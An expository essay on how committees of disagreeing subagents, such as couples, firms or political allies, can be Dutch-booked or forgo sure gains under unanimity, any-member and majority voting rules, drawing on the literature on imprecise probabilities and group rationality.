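# Dutch books against committees of disagreeing subagents

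## Credences, bets and agents made of parts

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person when it is offered, that together lose that person money whatever happens. Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, philosophers have used the idea to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. The argument is usually applied to one person whose beliefs break those rules. But households, firms and funds with two managers also take bets, and they can be Dutch-booked because their parts disagree, even when each part's beliefs obey the rules.

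A subagent is a part of an agent with its own consistent probabilities and its own values for outcomes. The composite agent is a committee that accepts a bet only if enough of its subagents approve. If one subagent's approval is enough, an outsider can win money from the committee for certain, and if every subagent has a veto, the committee turns down guaranteed gains. Philosophers still argue about what follows from this, in particular whether a rational agent has to bet as though it held one definite opinion about everything.

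### What a credence is worth

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1, that obeys the rules of probability. The easiest way to understand one is to imagine a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 thinks the ticket is worth 30 cents. She would buy it for 25 cents and sell it for 35, and at exactly 30 cents she is equally willing to buy or sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this way of inferring beliefs from bets to Ramsey and to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

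Under the rules of probability, something certain gets a credence of 1, and no credence is below 0. If two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen is the sum of their credences. So a person's credence in rain and her credence in no rain must add up to 1.

To judge a more complicated bet, she works out its expected value by multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability and adding the results. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not, and a person whose credence in rain is 20%. For her the bet is worth 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $4 = $6.80. Declining is worth nothing, so she accepts. The price of the ticket comes from the same calculation, since a 0.3 chance of $1 has an expected value of 30 cents.

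### Losing money and passing it up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the example of a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. He believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51 as well. He will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he spends $1.02 to collect $1 and loses two cents whether or not the statement is true.

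Credences that add up to less than 1 also lead to a sure loss. Someone who believes each of two sides only to degree 0.4 will sell a one-dollar ticket on each for 40 cents, collecting 80 cents in all, and then owe a dollar whichever side wins. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) sketches the general result that some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the betting odds do not act like probabilities.

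Obeying the rules protects a person from Dutch books. If he values each extra dollar the same, the expected value of several bets together is the sum of their separate expected values. So if he accepts only bets with positive expected value, all judged by the same probabilities, the whole collection has positive expected value too. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have negative expected value, so he will never accept a Dutch book, however many bets it contains and whatever order they arrive in.

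An agent can also do badly by refusing bets, which is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Suppose the man who believes each side to degree 0.4 only ever buys tickets, and an outsider offers him the two tickets at 45 cents each. He refuses both because each seems five cents too expensive. Together they would have cost him 90 cents and paid a dollar whatever happened. This is a forgone sure gain, a set of bets that an agent refuses one by one but that together were guaranteed to win money. Elga discusses the two cases together. The guaranteed gain is the mirror image of the Dutch book's guaranteed loss.

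The same addition shows that a person who bets by a single set of consistent probabilities also avoids this failure. Every bet he refuses has an expected value of zero or less, so the refused bets together do too. A guaranteed profit would have a positive expected value, so the refused bets cannot add up to one.

The distinction between taking a certain loss and passing up a certain gain hardly matters for someone who will always take one side of a bet or the other. The man who thinks 45 cents is too much to pay for either ticket would, if he also sold tickets, gladly sell each at that price, and selling both would lose him ten cents for certain. The distinction matters once an agent may decline both sides. Halpern points out that the classic Dutch book argument assumes people will post fair odds, at which they are equally willing to bet for or against an event, whereas a dealer in the stock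 market may buy and sell at different prices. A dealer with a wide enough gap between the two prices will never trade into a certain loss, but he may still pass up some certain gains.

The two failures also differ in their consequences. An outsider who finds a Dutch book can repeat it until the victim has nothing left or changes his behavior, while someone who passes up a sure gain still has what he started with. This difference does not settle whether both failures are equally irrational, but it is a reason to treat them separately.

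### Beliefs with more than one number

So far each person has had one number for each event. That often seems like too much to ask. In Elga's example, a stranger approaches you in the street and starts taking things out of a bag. The first is an ordinary tube of toothpaste, the second is a living jellyfish, and the third is more toothpaste, in a small tube for travelers. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on such people and no symmetry to reason from. Any exact figure, such as 54% or 18%, looks made up. Many philosophers have concluded that the right response is a range, such as 10% to 80%.

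Picking 50% isn't obviously open-minded, either. Halpern repeats an observation by the philosopher Henry Kyburg about a coin of unknown bias. If you give heads a probability of one half and treat the tosses as independent, you must be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will bring between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, even though you know nothing about the coin's bias.

The standard way to make the range exact is to represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions, each a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities to events. A set with more than one function is called an imprecise credence, and a single function is called a sharp credence. For the coin of unknown bias, the set has one function for every possible bias. For the bag, it might contain functions that give toothpaste a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

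It matters that this is a set of whole functions, because two states of belief with the same end points can respond differently to the same evidence. Halpern compares two bags of 100 marbles, each marble red, blue or yellow. For the first bag, you know only that there are at most 50 blue marbles and at most 50 yellow ones. For the second, you know only that the numbers of blue and yellow are equal. In both cases the probability of drawing blue runs from 0 to 0.5. If you then learn that the marble drawn is not red, the probability of blue becomes exactly one half for the second bag, but could be anything from 0 to 1 for the first.

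On one reading, the set describes a single person with thin evidence. Defenders of this reading hold that the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact number, no matter how much effort or computing power the person applies. Elga rejects this position because it would permit the person to refuse two bets, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a profit.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects instead that if nothing about the jellyfish justifies 0.44 over a neighboring number, nothing justifies a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr proposes that a person in this position should be uncertain about which credence to have, and that sharp credences can express that uncertainty.

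People on both sides of this argument describe the set as a committee. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of imprecise probabilities, each function gives the opinions of one member of a "credal committee", and the members collectively represent what you believe. The encyclopedia credits this interpretation to the philosopher James Joyce, who credits Elga. Carr, describing the model that Joyce defended in 2010, adds that the committee "decides by unanimous vote", meaning that if every function favors an action, you are rationally required to take it. Even defenders of imprecise credences disagree about what to do when the functions conflict.

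On the other reading, the committee is literal. Each function belongs to a real part with settled credences, and the spread between the functions is disagreement among the parts. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that sets of probabilities suit groups of this kind, and that a single person can be in conflict in the same way. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana likewise dispute the common assumption that a group's opinion must be a single probability distribution.

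Averaging the members' credences can discard a judgment they all share, as an example adapted from the encyclopedia shows. Two forecasters agree that rain in Lima and rain in Oslo are independent. One gives each city a 1/3 chance of rain, and the other gives each 2/3. The average for each city is 1/2, so if the cities were independent, the chance of rain in both would be 1/4. But the forecasters' own figures for rain in both are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, slightly more than 1/4. The averaged opinion therefore treats rain in Lima as evidence of rain in Oslo, which both forecasters deny. This does not rule out acting on an average.

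The committee comparison helps us picture a set of probability functions, but it leaves out most of what real committee members can do. Unlike probability functions, two real subagents can agree on future decisions and hold each other to the agreement, and they can bet against each other if each has its own money. An argument that a mind with imprecise credences has no good way to choose may therefore fail against a divided firm, which has more ways of choosing. Carr's complaint also has much less force against the firm, because nobody needs evidence to justify the exact ends of a range when those ends are just what two people happen to think.

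### Ann and Bob

The simplest committee has two members. Ann and Bob are considering bets on an event H, such as rain tomorrow. Ann's credence in H is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.8. They have seen the same evidence but started from different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing it. The two credences are the ends of Elga's range, which Mahtani (2016) also uses in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, noting that the exact numbers do not matter.

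Ann and Bob share a purse. Both care about the total amount of money in it, and a dollar in it is worth the same to each of them. They disagree only about the facts. A subagent endorses a bet when its own probabilities give the bet a positive expected value. Here is what each of them expects the purse to gain from buying a ticket that pays $1 if H happens.

| Price of the ticket | Ann's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
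|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | +5 cents | +75 cents |
| 40 cents | −30 cents | +40 cents |
| 90 cents | −80 cents | −10 cents |

Ann and Bob both want to buy below 10 cents and sell above 80 cents. Between those prices, Bob wants to buy and Ann wants to sell.

Elga's imprecise believer has every probability from 0.1 to 0.8 in the range, while this committee has only 0.1 and 0.8. The difference doesn't matter for any single bet on H, because the bet's expected value changes linearly with the probability of H. If it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them, and if it is positive anywhere between them, it is positive at one end at least. So adding members with opinions between Ann's and Bob's would never change whether a bet on H has unanimous support, and none of the new members would endorse a bet on H that both Ann and Bob opposed.

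The example assumes that money is linear, meaning that the tenth dollar is worth as much as the first, and that every bet pays out. Elga assumes linearity only for convenience and says that his examples would work without it. The second assumption limits which claims can be bet on, because someone must eventually be able to tell whether H happened. Elga mentions the claim that the number of humans born in 1984 was even. A credence near one half is clearly right for this claim, but no bookmaker could ever pay out on it.

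Nobody can influence H, either, and accepting a bet provides no evidence about it. Tomorrow's weather meets these conditions, but as Elga notes, a World Series bet placed by one of the players may not, because the player may think that his choice of bet bears on who will win. Finally, neither Ann nor Bob treats an outsider's offer, or the other's opinion, as evidence about H. In real life, a stranger eager to bet on rain may well have seen a better forecast, and a sensible person would take that into account.

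## Two rules for accepting bets: every member agrees, or any member agrees

When Bob wants to buy a ticket at a given price and Ann wants to sell it, their committee can require every member to approve a bet or let any one member approve it.

A bet X assigns an amount of money to each state, meaning each way things might turn out. The amount is negative in states where the bet loses. The members are numbered 1 to n, and E_i[X] is the expected value of X under member i's probabilities. Member i endorses X if E_i[X] > 0.

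- Under the unanimity rule, the committee accepts X if E_i[X] > 0 for every member i.
- Under the any-member rule, the committee accepts X if E_i[X] > 0 for at least one member i.

The unanimity rule depends only on the member who likes the bet least, and the any-member rule only on the member who likes it most. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) write both rules this way in *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts*, as conditions on the minimum and the maximum over a group's forecasts. Unlike Ann and Bob's committee, they count a member who is exactly indifferent as approving.

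Economists have also used both rules to describe a single undecided person. In Truman Bewley's model, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes as a unanimity rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it looks better under every probability function in a set. In *Justifiable preferences*, Lehrer and Teper (2011) studied people who need only one function in the set to support a choice and can cite that function to justify it.

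Under both rules, the committee decides on each bet without considering the bets it already holds. This would be harmless if Ann or Bob were betting alone.

### Why unanimity never leads to a sure loss

Suppose that a committee using the unanimity rule has accepted the bets X_1, X_2, …, X_m. Pick any member, say Ann. She endorsed every one of these bets, so by her probabilities the whole collection has a positive expected value:

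E_Ann[X_1 + … + X_m] = E_Ann[X_1] + … + E_Ann[X_m] > 0.

So, as with a single consistent bettor, the accepted bets cannot form a Dutch book.

The proof uses only one member's probabilities, so if Ann's are consistent and she has a veto, the committee is safe from Dutch books even if everyone else's are inconsistent. Her veto doesn't guarantee that the committee will make money, because she may still be badly wrong about the weather.

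The result also covers bets that the committee makes after learning something, as long as the members update by conditionalizing. Suppose they look at the morning sky before some of their bets. A member conditionalizes if, when she sees clouds, her new credence in H equals her earlier credence in H given clouds. Halpern calls updating every function this way the obvious approach for a set of probability functions.

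A bet made after seeing clouds is equivalent to a bet made the night before that is cancelled if the sky is clear. Suppose Ann gives clouds a probability of 0.2, and H a probability of 0.4 if there are clouds. Once she has seen clouds, buying a ticket on H for 30 cents gives her an expected profit of 10 cents. The night before, with the cancellation clause, the same purchase has an expected profit of 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents. Multiplying by the probability of clouds makes the expected profit smaller but cannot change its sign.

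Now let B_1, B_2, … be the different things the members might learn, exactly one of which will happen. Let X be the total of the early bets, and let Y_k be the total of the bets the committee would accept after learning B_k. By member i's original probabilities, the whole plan is worth

E_i[X] + P_i(B_1) × E_i[Y_1 given B_1] + P_i(B_2) × E_i[Y_2 given B_2] + …

No term is negative and at least one is positive, so the plan cannot lose in every state. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) proves the result for a single bettor, also by translating later bets into earlier conditional ones. The result for committees holds even if members disagree about what they are likely to learn, because each member's sum uses that member's own probabilities. Nakamura and Yanagita study this kind of disagreement in its own right.

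Someone who does not conditionalize can lose money for certain. Suppose a bettor's credence in rain is 0.5, and she has announced that tomorrow it will be 0.6 whatever she sees. An outsider can buy a $1 ticket on rain from her for 50 cents today and sell it back to her for 60 cents tomorrow. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the greatest sure loss such a bettor can suffer. Let D be the largest gap, over all events, between her present probability and the average of the probabilities she expects to have after learning. If she must always be able to cover the tickets she has sold, her greatest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of her starting wealth. Here D is 0.1, so she can lose about 9 percent.

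To make this kind of Dutch book, the outsider has to know in advance how the bettor will update. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* repeats the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's point that a bettor can escape it by not announcing this. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) shows that when forecasts become known only one at a time, inconsistency between earlier and later forecasts never gives an outsider a risk-free gain. A committee that requires unanimity needs just one member who conditionalizes to avoid the Dutch book, for the same reason that it needs just one with consistent probabilities.

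One of the extended proof's two assumptions is that the members all learn the same thing. If each has private evidence, whether the committee bets depends on what the other members have seen, and Ann's calculation leaves that out.

The other assumption is that money is linear. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) drop it in *Nonlinear desirability theory* and give an example with four states, in which a bettor accepts a bet only if it loses in at most one state. If he learns that the real state is one of the first two, he takes a bet that loses in one of them and wins in the other, and he does the same if he learns that it is one of the last two. But this plan loses in two of the four states, so by his own rule he should have refused it at the start. They note that this kind of conflict cannot arise if money is linear and there are only finitely many things he could learn.

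### Why the any-member rule gives no such protection

Under the any-member rule, there may be no member who endorsed every bet the committee accepted, in which case the proof does not apply. Suppose an outsider offers to buy a ticket on H from the committee for 15 cents. Ann approves because she thinks the ticket is worth 10 cents. He then offers to sell the committee a ticket on H for 75 cents, and Bob approves because he thinks it is worth 80. The tickets cancel out, so the committee loses 60 cents whether or not H is true. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a husband and wife with joint finances, who can lose money in the same way.

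If one member's credence in an event is even slightly higher than another's, the outsider can choose two prices between those credences, buy a bet on the event at the lower price and sell it at the higher.

Members who start with identical priors can also be Dutch-booked if they learn different things. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (Rabinowicz and Bovens 2009) describes three players who each receive a black or a white hat at random, in the dark. The chance that the hats are not all the same color is 3/4, so a ticket paying $4 in that case is worth $3, and a bookie sells the group one at that price. When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same color, and her credence that the three are not all the same drops to 1/2. The bookie now offers to buy a ticket for $2 from anyone who steps forward. If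 someone sells, the group loses $1 whatever the colors of the hats.

Rabinowicz and Bovens argue that rational players would not step forward, even though $2 matches their credence. Suppose a player sees two matching hats and cares about the group's total. If all three hats match, the other two players also see matching hats and will offer to sell, so her own offer makes no difference. If her hat is the odd one out, only she would offer, which would cost the group $2. She therefore does better by keeping quiet. They conclude that a credence is not the same as a price one should post in public. Their players avoid the Dutch book by considering when their approval will make a difference, a step that is not required when the any-member rule is applied mechanically.

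### How the two rules mirror each other

Except in ties, a committee using the any-member rule accepts a bet X exactly when the same members using the unanimity rule would not accept the opposite bet, −X. The bet −X is the other side of X, with wins and losses swapped. Every member agrees to −X if and only if every member expects X to lose money. So if −X lacks unanimous support, at least one member expects X to make money or break even. If any member expects X to make money, the committee accepts it under the any-member rule. The equivalence fails only when the highest expected value any member assigns to X is exactly zero.

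*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) uses this relation to connect what a person judges to be better with what the person may choose. One option counts as better if it is at least as good by every probability function in the set. The person may choose an option unless the alternative is strictly better by every function. The judgments are consistent but can leave some pairs of options unranked, while the choice rule always permits at least one option from a pair but can allow cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

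A consumer from a textbook by the economist David Kreps illustrates the circles. He is sure that 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine are better than 3 cans and 10 bottles, but he cannot rank either against 20 cans and 6 bottles. His preferences allow him to swap 4 and 11 for 20 and 6, and then 20 and 6 for 3 and 10, which leaves him with less beer and less wine than he started with. The committee that sells at 15 cents on Ann's approval and buys at 75 on Bob's makes the same kind of mistake.

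The mirror relation also holds for collections of bets. Suppose a committee using the unanimity rule refuses, one by one, several bets that together would have won money for certain. Then, ties aside, the same members using the any-member rule would accept the opposite of each bet, and those opposite bets together lose money for certain. Conversely, if an outsider could make a Dutch book against a committee using the any-member rule, the same members would forgo a sure gain when offered the other side of each bet under the unanimity rule.

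Under the any-member rule, a committee never passes up a sure gain. It refuses a bet only if no member expects to profit from it, so no member expects to profit from all the refused bets together.

### Buying and selling prices

A ticket that pays $1 if H happens and costs q is worth p_i − q to a member with credence p_i. Under the unanimity rule, the committee buys only if q is below the lowest credence and sells only if q is above the highest. Ann and Bob's committee therefore buys below 10 cents, sells above 80 cents, and does nothing in between. Under the any-member rule, it buys at any price below 80 cents and sells at any price above 10 cents, so between those prices it will either buy or sell.

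Writers on imprecise probability call the lowest credence in a set the event's lower probability and the highest its upper probability. Halpern shows that an event's lower probability is always 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite. The lower probability of H is 0.1, from Ann, and that of not-H is 0.2, from Bob, so the upper probabilities are 0.8 for H and 0.9 for not-H. Under the unanimity rule, if the committee has to buy a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H separately, it will pay less than 30 cents in total for the two, which together are certain to pay a dollar. Under the any-member rule, it will pay almost 80 cents for the ticket on H and almost 90 cents for the ticket on not-H, or nearly $1.70 for a dollar.

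For more general bets, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* defines the lower prevision as the most a person would pay for a bet and the upper prevision as the least that person would sell it for. In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned de Finetti's assumption that the two must be equal, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without that assumption.

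An outsider who deals with people separately gets the any-member prices even if they have never agreed on a rule. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that if there is no limit on stakes, an opponent will deal only with whoever offers the best price. Each of his experts has a range of probabilities, buying at the bottom of it and selling at the top. If one expert's range is 0.2 to 0.3 and another's is 0.4 to 0.5, the outsider can buy from the first at 0.3 and sell to the second at 0.4. If their ranges overlapped, he could make no certain profit on that event. Ann and Bob each have a single probability, so any difference between them lets the outsider make a certain profit.

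The theory of desirable gambles works with the accepted bets themselves instead of prices. The Encyclopedia's supplement lists four conditions for a coherent set:

- If two bets are in the set, so is their sum.
- If a bet is in the set, so is the same bet at any larger or smaller stake.
- Every bet that wins in all states is in the set.
- No bet that loses in all states is in the set.

The bets that a committee accepts under the unanimity rule meet all four conditions. Under the any-member rule, they meet the last three but not the first, because combining a bet that only Ann likes with a bet that only Bob likes may produce a bet that neither likes.

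In this language, the unanimity rule accepts the intersection of the members' sets, and the any-member rule accepts their union. Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon note in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling* that the intersection of coherent sets is always coherent. But if two members have different sharp credences, no coherent set contains the union of their sets, so the committee cannot become coherent by accepting more bets and has to give some up.

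Conversely, any coherent bettor with separate buying and selling prices pays what some committee would pay under the unanimity rule. This follows from the envelope theorem, which states that a bettor's buying prices are coherent if and only if they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability functions. The prices alone may not determine which functions are in the set.

Unanimity becomes more restrictive as a committee grows, because a new member can only lower the buying prices and raise the selling prices. Nau complains that pooling sets of probabilities in this way reflects only the least informative opinions, although one might hope that asking more experts would produce a more precise answer. Casanova and colleagues give an extreme case in which four friends are planning a weekend and one of them, David, considers every probability for sun, cloud and rain possible. If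 David has a veto, the group accepts only bets that might win and cannot lose.

### Four bets for Ann and Bob

The table shows both rules applied to two pairs of bets on H. The last column shows what the same bets are worth to a single bettor whose credence in H is 0.45, halfway between Ann's 0.1 and Bob's 0.8.

| Bet | If H | If not H | Ann expects | Bob expects | Single bettor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
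| 1a | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5.00 | +$3.75 |
| 1b | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10.00 | +$1.25 |
| 2a | −$15 | +$10 | +$7.50 | −$10.00 | −$1.25 |
| 2b | +$10 | −$15 | −$12.50 | +$5.00 | −$3.75 |

Whatever happens, bets 1a and 1b together win $5, and bets 2a and 2b together lose $5. Ann and Bob disagree about all four. Under the unanimity rule, the committee therefore refuses every bet, so it avoids the loss on pair 2 but misses the certain $5 on pair 1. Elga's case for sharp credences relies on a refusal of this kind. Under the any-member rule, the committee accepts every bet, so it wins $5 on pair 1 and loses $5 on pair 2. Bet 2a is the other side of bet 1b, and bet 2b is the other side of bet 1a, so the missed gain and the accepted loss come from the same disagreement.

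The single bettor takes both bets in pair 1 and refuses both in pair 2, as would anyone with a credence between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, a single bettor takes one bet from each pair. Ann, on her own, would take 1a and 2a. She would give up the certain $5 from holding both bets in pair 1 only because she prefers to hold 1a by itself, which she thinks is worth $12.50. Under the unanimity rule, the committee takes neither bet from pair 1, although both members would rather have the two together than nothing.

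If the outsider offered each pair of bets as a single package, both rules would give sensible results. Ann and Bob both value pair 1 at +$5 and pair 2 at −$5, so under either rule the committee would accept pair 1 and refuse pair 2. The rules give bad results because the committee decides on each bet separately.

### Majority vote

Majority vote seems a natural compromise between the two rules, and it works for bets on a single event. Suppose a third member with a credence of 0.45 joins Ann and Bob. The more likely a member thinks H is, the more she favors bets on H and the less she favors bets against it. The member with the middle credence is therefore always in the majority, and the committee bets exactly as she would alone. It takes pair 1 and refuses pair 2.

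With three possible states, majority vote can fail. Suppose each of three members is certain of a different state. An outsider offers them three bets, one for each state, and each bet loses $3 if its state occurs and wins $1 otherwise. Each member expects to lose $3 on the bet for her own state and win $1 on each of the others, so she votes for the other two. Each bet gets two votes out of three, and the committee accepts all of them. Whichever state occurs, one bet loses $3 and the other two win $1 each, so the committee loses $1. Every member could have predicted this loss, and none would have voted for the three bets as a package.

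The example also works if the members are uncertain. A member endorses bet k whenever her credence in state k is below 1/4, so it is enough for each member to give her favorite state a credence above 1/2 and divide the rest equally between the other two. If the committee is instead offered the other side of each bet, each bet gets only one vote, so the committee rejects all three, even though accepting them all would win it $1 in every state.

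Nakamura and Yanagita describe a family of rules that includes majority vote. The committee has a list of groups, and it accepts a bet if every member of at least one group endorses it. Under the unanimity rule, the only group is the whole committee. Under the any-member rule, each member is a group of one. Under majority vote, every set of more than half the members is a group.

Such a rule protects the committee from Dutch books, whatever its members believe, if and only if some member belongs to every group on the list. That member has endorsed every bet the committee accepts, so the proof for unanimity applies. If there is no such member, an outsider can adapt the three-state example. He picks several groups that no single member belongs to all of, and matches each group to a different state. The example then works if each member is certain of a state whose group excludes her. Even requiring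 nine votes out of ten is not enough. With ten states and ten members, each certain of a different state, the outsider can offer one bet per state that loses $10 in that state and wins $1 in any other. Every bet gets nine votes, and the committee loses $1 overall in every state.

Casanova and colleagues prove a related theorem about committees whose accepted bets must always form a coherent set, a stronger requirement than avoiding Dutch books. They assume that there are at least three states, members may hold any coherent opinions, and the committee accepts whatever everyone endorses. If acceptance of a bet depends only on who endorses it, and all members count equally, the unanimity rule is the only one possible. If members need not count equally, the committee accepts a bet when everyone in some fixed group endorses it, and ignores all other members. If the committee must also take one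 side or the other of every bet, and its members have sharp opinions, that group has only one member, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

A committee of equals must therefore use more information than a list of who endorses each bet if it wants to accept more bets than unanimity allows and still avoid sure losses. It could ask the members for their credences and bet on an average, such as 0.45 for Ann and Bob. Casanova and colleagues show that if a committee always forms a single probability function and accepts every bet its members unanimously endorse, that function must be a weighted average of the members' own, though the weights may change when their opinions do.

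## When any member can bet for the whole: the sure loss

In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), David Christensen describes a bookie who meets a married couple out shopping. The husband's credence in rain that day is 25% and his wife's is 50%. The bookie bets the husband $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then bets the wife $2 against her $2 that it will stay dry. Each spouse thinks the bet is fair and accepts. If it rains, the husband pays $3 and his wife collects $2. If it stays dry, he collects $1 and she pays $2. Either way, their joint account loses $1. Easwaran and Stern quote the story in full in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* and build their own theory of group rationality around it.

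In terms of tickets, the husband has sold four $1 tickets on rain at 25 cents each, and his wife has bought four at 50 cents each. Neither expects to gain at these prices, so strictly speaking neither endorses the bet. But if the bookie paid the husband 30 cents a ticket and charged the wife 45, both would expect to gain, and the couple would still lose 60 cents.

J. M. Ryder had made the same point ten years earlier, in *Consequences of a simple extension of the dutch book argument* (1981). Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate it with two men whose credences in Donald Trump's re-election are 0.25 and 0.15. Alice charges the first man $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if Trump wins, and buys an identical ticket from the second man for $15. She keeps $10 whoever wins the election. Each man's credences obey the rules of probability, and if the two never speak, neither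 will notice that together they have lost $10.

### How much the outsider can take

Let p_max be the highest credence in H on a committee and p_min the lowest. Under the any-member rule, an outsider can sell the committee a $1 ticket on H for just under p_max and buy one from it for just over p_min, so his certain profit on each pair of tickets can come as close as he likes to

p_max − p_min.

For Ann and Bob, the limit is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, or 70 cents a pair. The outsider buys at 11 cents and sells at 79, making 68 cents a pair.

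He can't do better by buying and selling different numbers of tickets. Suppose he sells the committee *a* tickets and buys *b* from it. He takes in less than a × p_max − b × p_min. If he has sold more than he has bought, he is worst off when H happens, because he then owes a − b dollars. His profit in that case is less than

a × p_max − b × p_min − (a − b) = b × (p_max − p_min) − (a − b) × (1 − p_max).

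The last term can only reduce his profit, so his guaranteed profit is less than 70 cents for each ticket he bought. If he has bought more tickets than he has sold, he is worst off when H does not happen, and by similar algebra his guaranteed profit is less than 70 cents for each ticket he sold. Tickets on not-H don't help him, since selling one for 30 cents is the same bet as buying a ticket on H for 70 cents.

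The any-member rule does not limit the number of pairs. At 68 cents a pair, a thousand pairs would cost Ann and Bob $680.

Small disagreements can add up. Suppose one forecaster gives sun, cloud, rain and snow probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. They differ by only ten points on each kind of weather. But the first thinks the chance of sun or cloud is 70% and the second thinks it is 50%, so together they can lose almost 20 cents on a "sun or cloud" ticket.

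The members can face a sure loss even when their opinions are about different events. In an example from Richard Pettigrew's *Should we agree?* (2022), one person has credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow, and another has credence 0.8 in rain *and* wind. An outsider can buy a $1 ticket on rain from the first for 61 cents and sell the second a $1 ticket on rain and wind for 79 cents. He keeps the 18-cent difference, because whenever he has to pay the second person, the first has to pay him the same amount. If it rains without wind, he makes a dollar more. Pettigrew shows that an outsider can find bets of this kind if and only if no single probability function agrees with all the members' credences.

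### Do spouses have to agree about the weather?

Christensen thinks a couple obviously don't have to agree with each other, even if they share a bank account. He objects to diachronic Dutch books, in which the bets come at different times, but not to Dutch books against one person at one time. The Dutch book against the bettor whose credence in rain was sure to go from 0.5 to 0.6 is diachronic. If we replace her future self with a husband whose credence is 0.6, the bets and the loss are the same. Christensen argues that if the couple's loss does not show that they must agree with each other, the bettor's loss does not show that she must agree with her future self. So a diachronic Dutch book cannot establish that people must update by conditionalization.

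Forgetting gives some support to this view. The philosopher W. J. Talbott pointed out that you may be sure today of what you had for breakfast and expect to be much less sure in a year. A bookie could sell you a ticket on your breakfast now and buy it back for less next year. You would lose money, but forgetting a breakfast is not irrational.

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, accepts that the two kinds of Dutch book are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. He compares disagreeing people, and the successive selves of one person, to parallel processors in one computer. If two processors report different values and nothing else can check them, the system has no way to determine which is right, a problem computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. Two friends who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals are in the same position. Splitting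 the difference would give the right total only if their mistakes exactly canceled out.

A person acting alone who makes an arithmetic mistake is also open to a Dutch book, so Miller sees no principled reason to condemn one kind of Dutch book and excuse the others. He thinks ideally rational agents would have no such faults and would all start from the same prior, but he doesn't expect this of human beings. He advises partners with a joint checking account not to visit a bookie together if they think they disagree.

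The comparison works well for a restaurant bill, which has one correct total, but less well for Ann and Bob, who started from different priors and made no mistake that a third person could find. Miller has to count this difference as a fault because he holds that rationality determines which priors everyone should start from. Christensen doesn't have to accept that.

### Shared money and a way to talk

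Darrell Rowbottom, in a reply to Christensen that Easwaran and Stern also quote, argues that a couple cannot rationally go on making such bets if they could prevent these losses by talking and both want to keep their money. He and his wife, for example, consult each other before either invests a significant amount of their shared money.

The members can agree on a betting rate and still hold different opinions. Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, takes a group's degree of belief to be a betting rate that its members have agreed on, not a belief that each of them personally holds. If Christensen's couple agreed that a ticket on rain is worth 40 cents for the joint account, the bookie would have no gap to exploit, even if one of them still believed 25% and the other 50%.

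Easwaran and Stern mostly side with Rowbottom, but they agree with Christensen that nothing requires people in general to have matching credences. They think a group is under pressure to be consistent when its members share something they value and can coordinate in pursuing it. They apply the same test to the successive selves of one person.

Easwaran and Stern take their main examples from politics. Paul and Mitch belong to the same party and sit in different houses of Congress. Paul's credence that the stock market will rise in March is 2/3, and Mitch's is 1/3. Paul does something that will gain the party one point in the polls if the market rises and lose it two if the market falls. Mitch does something that will gain the party one point if the market falls and lose it two if the market rises. Each expects his own action to break even, but together they lose the party a point whether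 the market rises or falls. Easwaran and Stern say that the two should have coordinated, since they want the same thing and could have talked.

Nancy belongs to the other party. If her actions and Paul's together cost Paul's party a point, neither has made a mistake, and Nancy may welcome the loss. Sheldon is a billionaire who runs a political action committee and wants Paul's party to win, but the law forbids him to coordinate strategy with Paul. If he and Paul work against each other, the party loses as much as it did through Paul and Mitch. Easwaran and Stern consider this unfortunate but not irrational.

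They also return to the shopping trip. In the parking lot, nothing the couple are doing together depends on the weather, and they can reasonably ignore the possibility of meeting a clever bookie. Inside the store, they are buying that evening's dinner. If she expects sun and he expects rain, she may buy strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire, so they pay for two dinners and eat only one. If they had talked, they might have bought pasta, which suits any weather.

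In the dinner example, the couple waste money without any bookie, just because each of them acts on a different forecast. This matters because the usual complaint about Dutch books is that clever bookies are rare.

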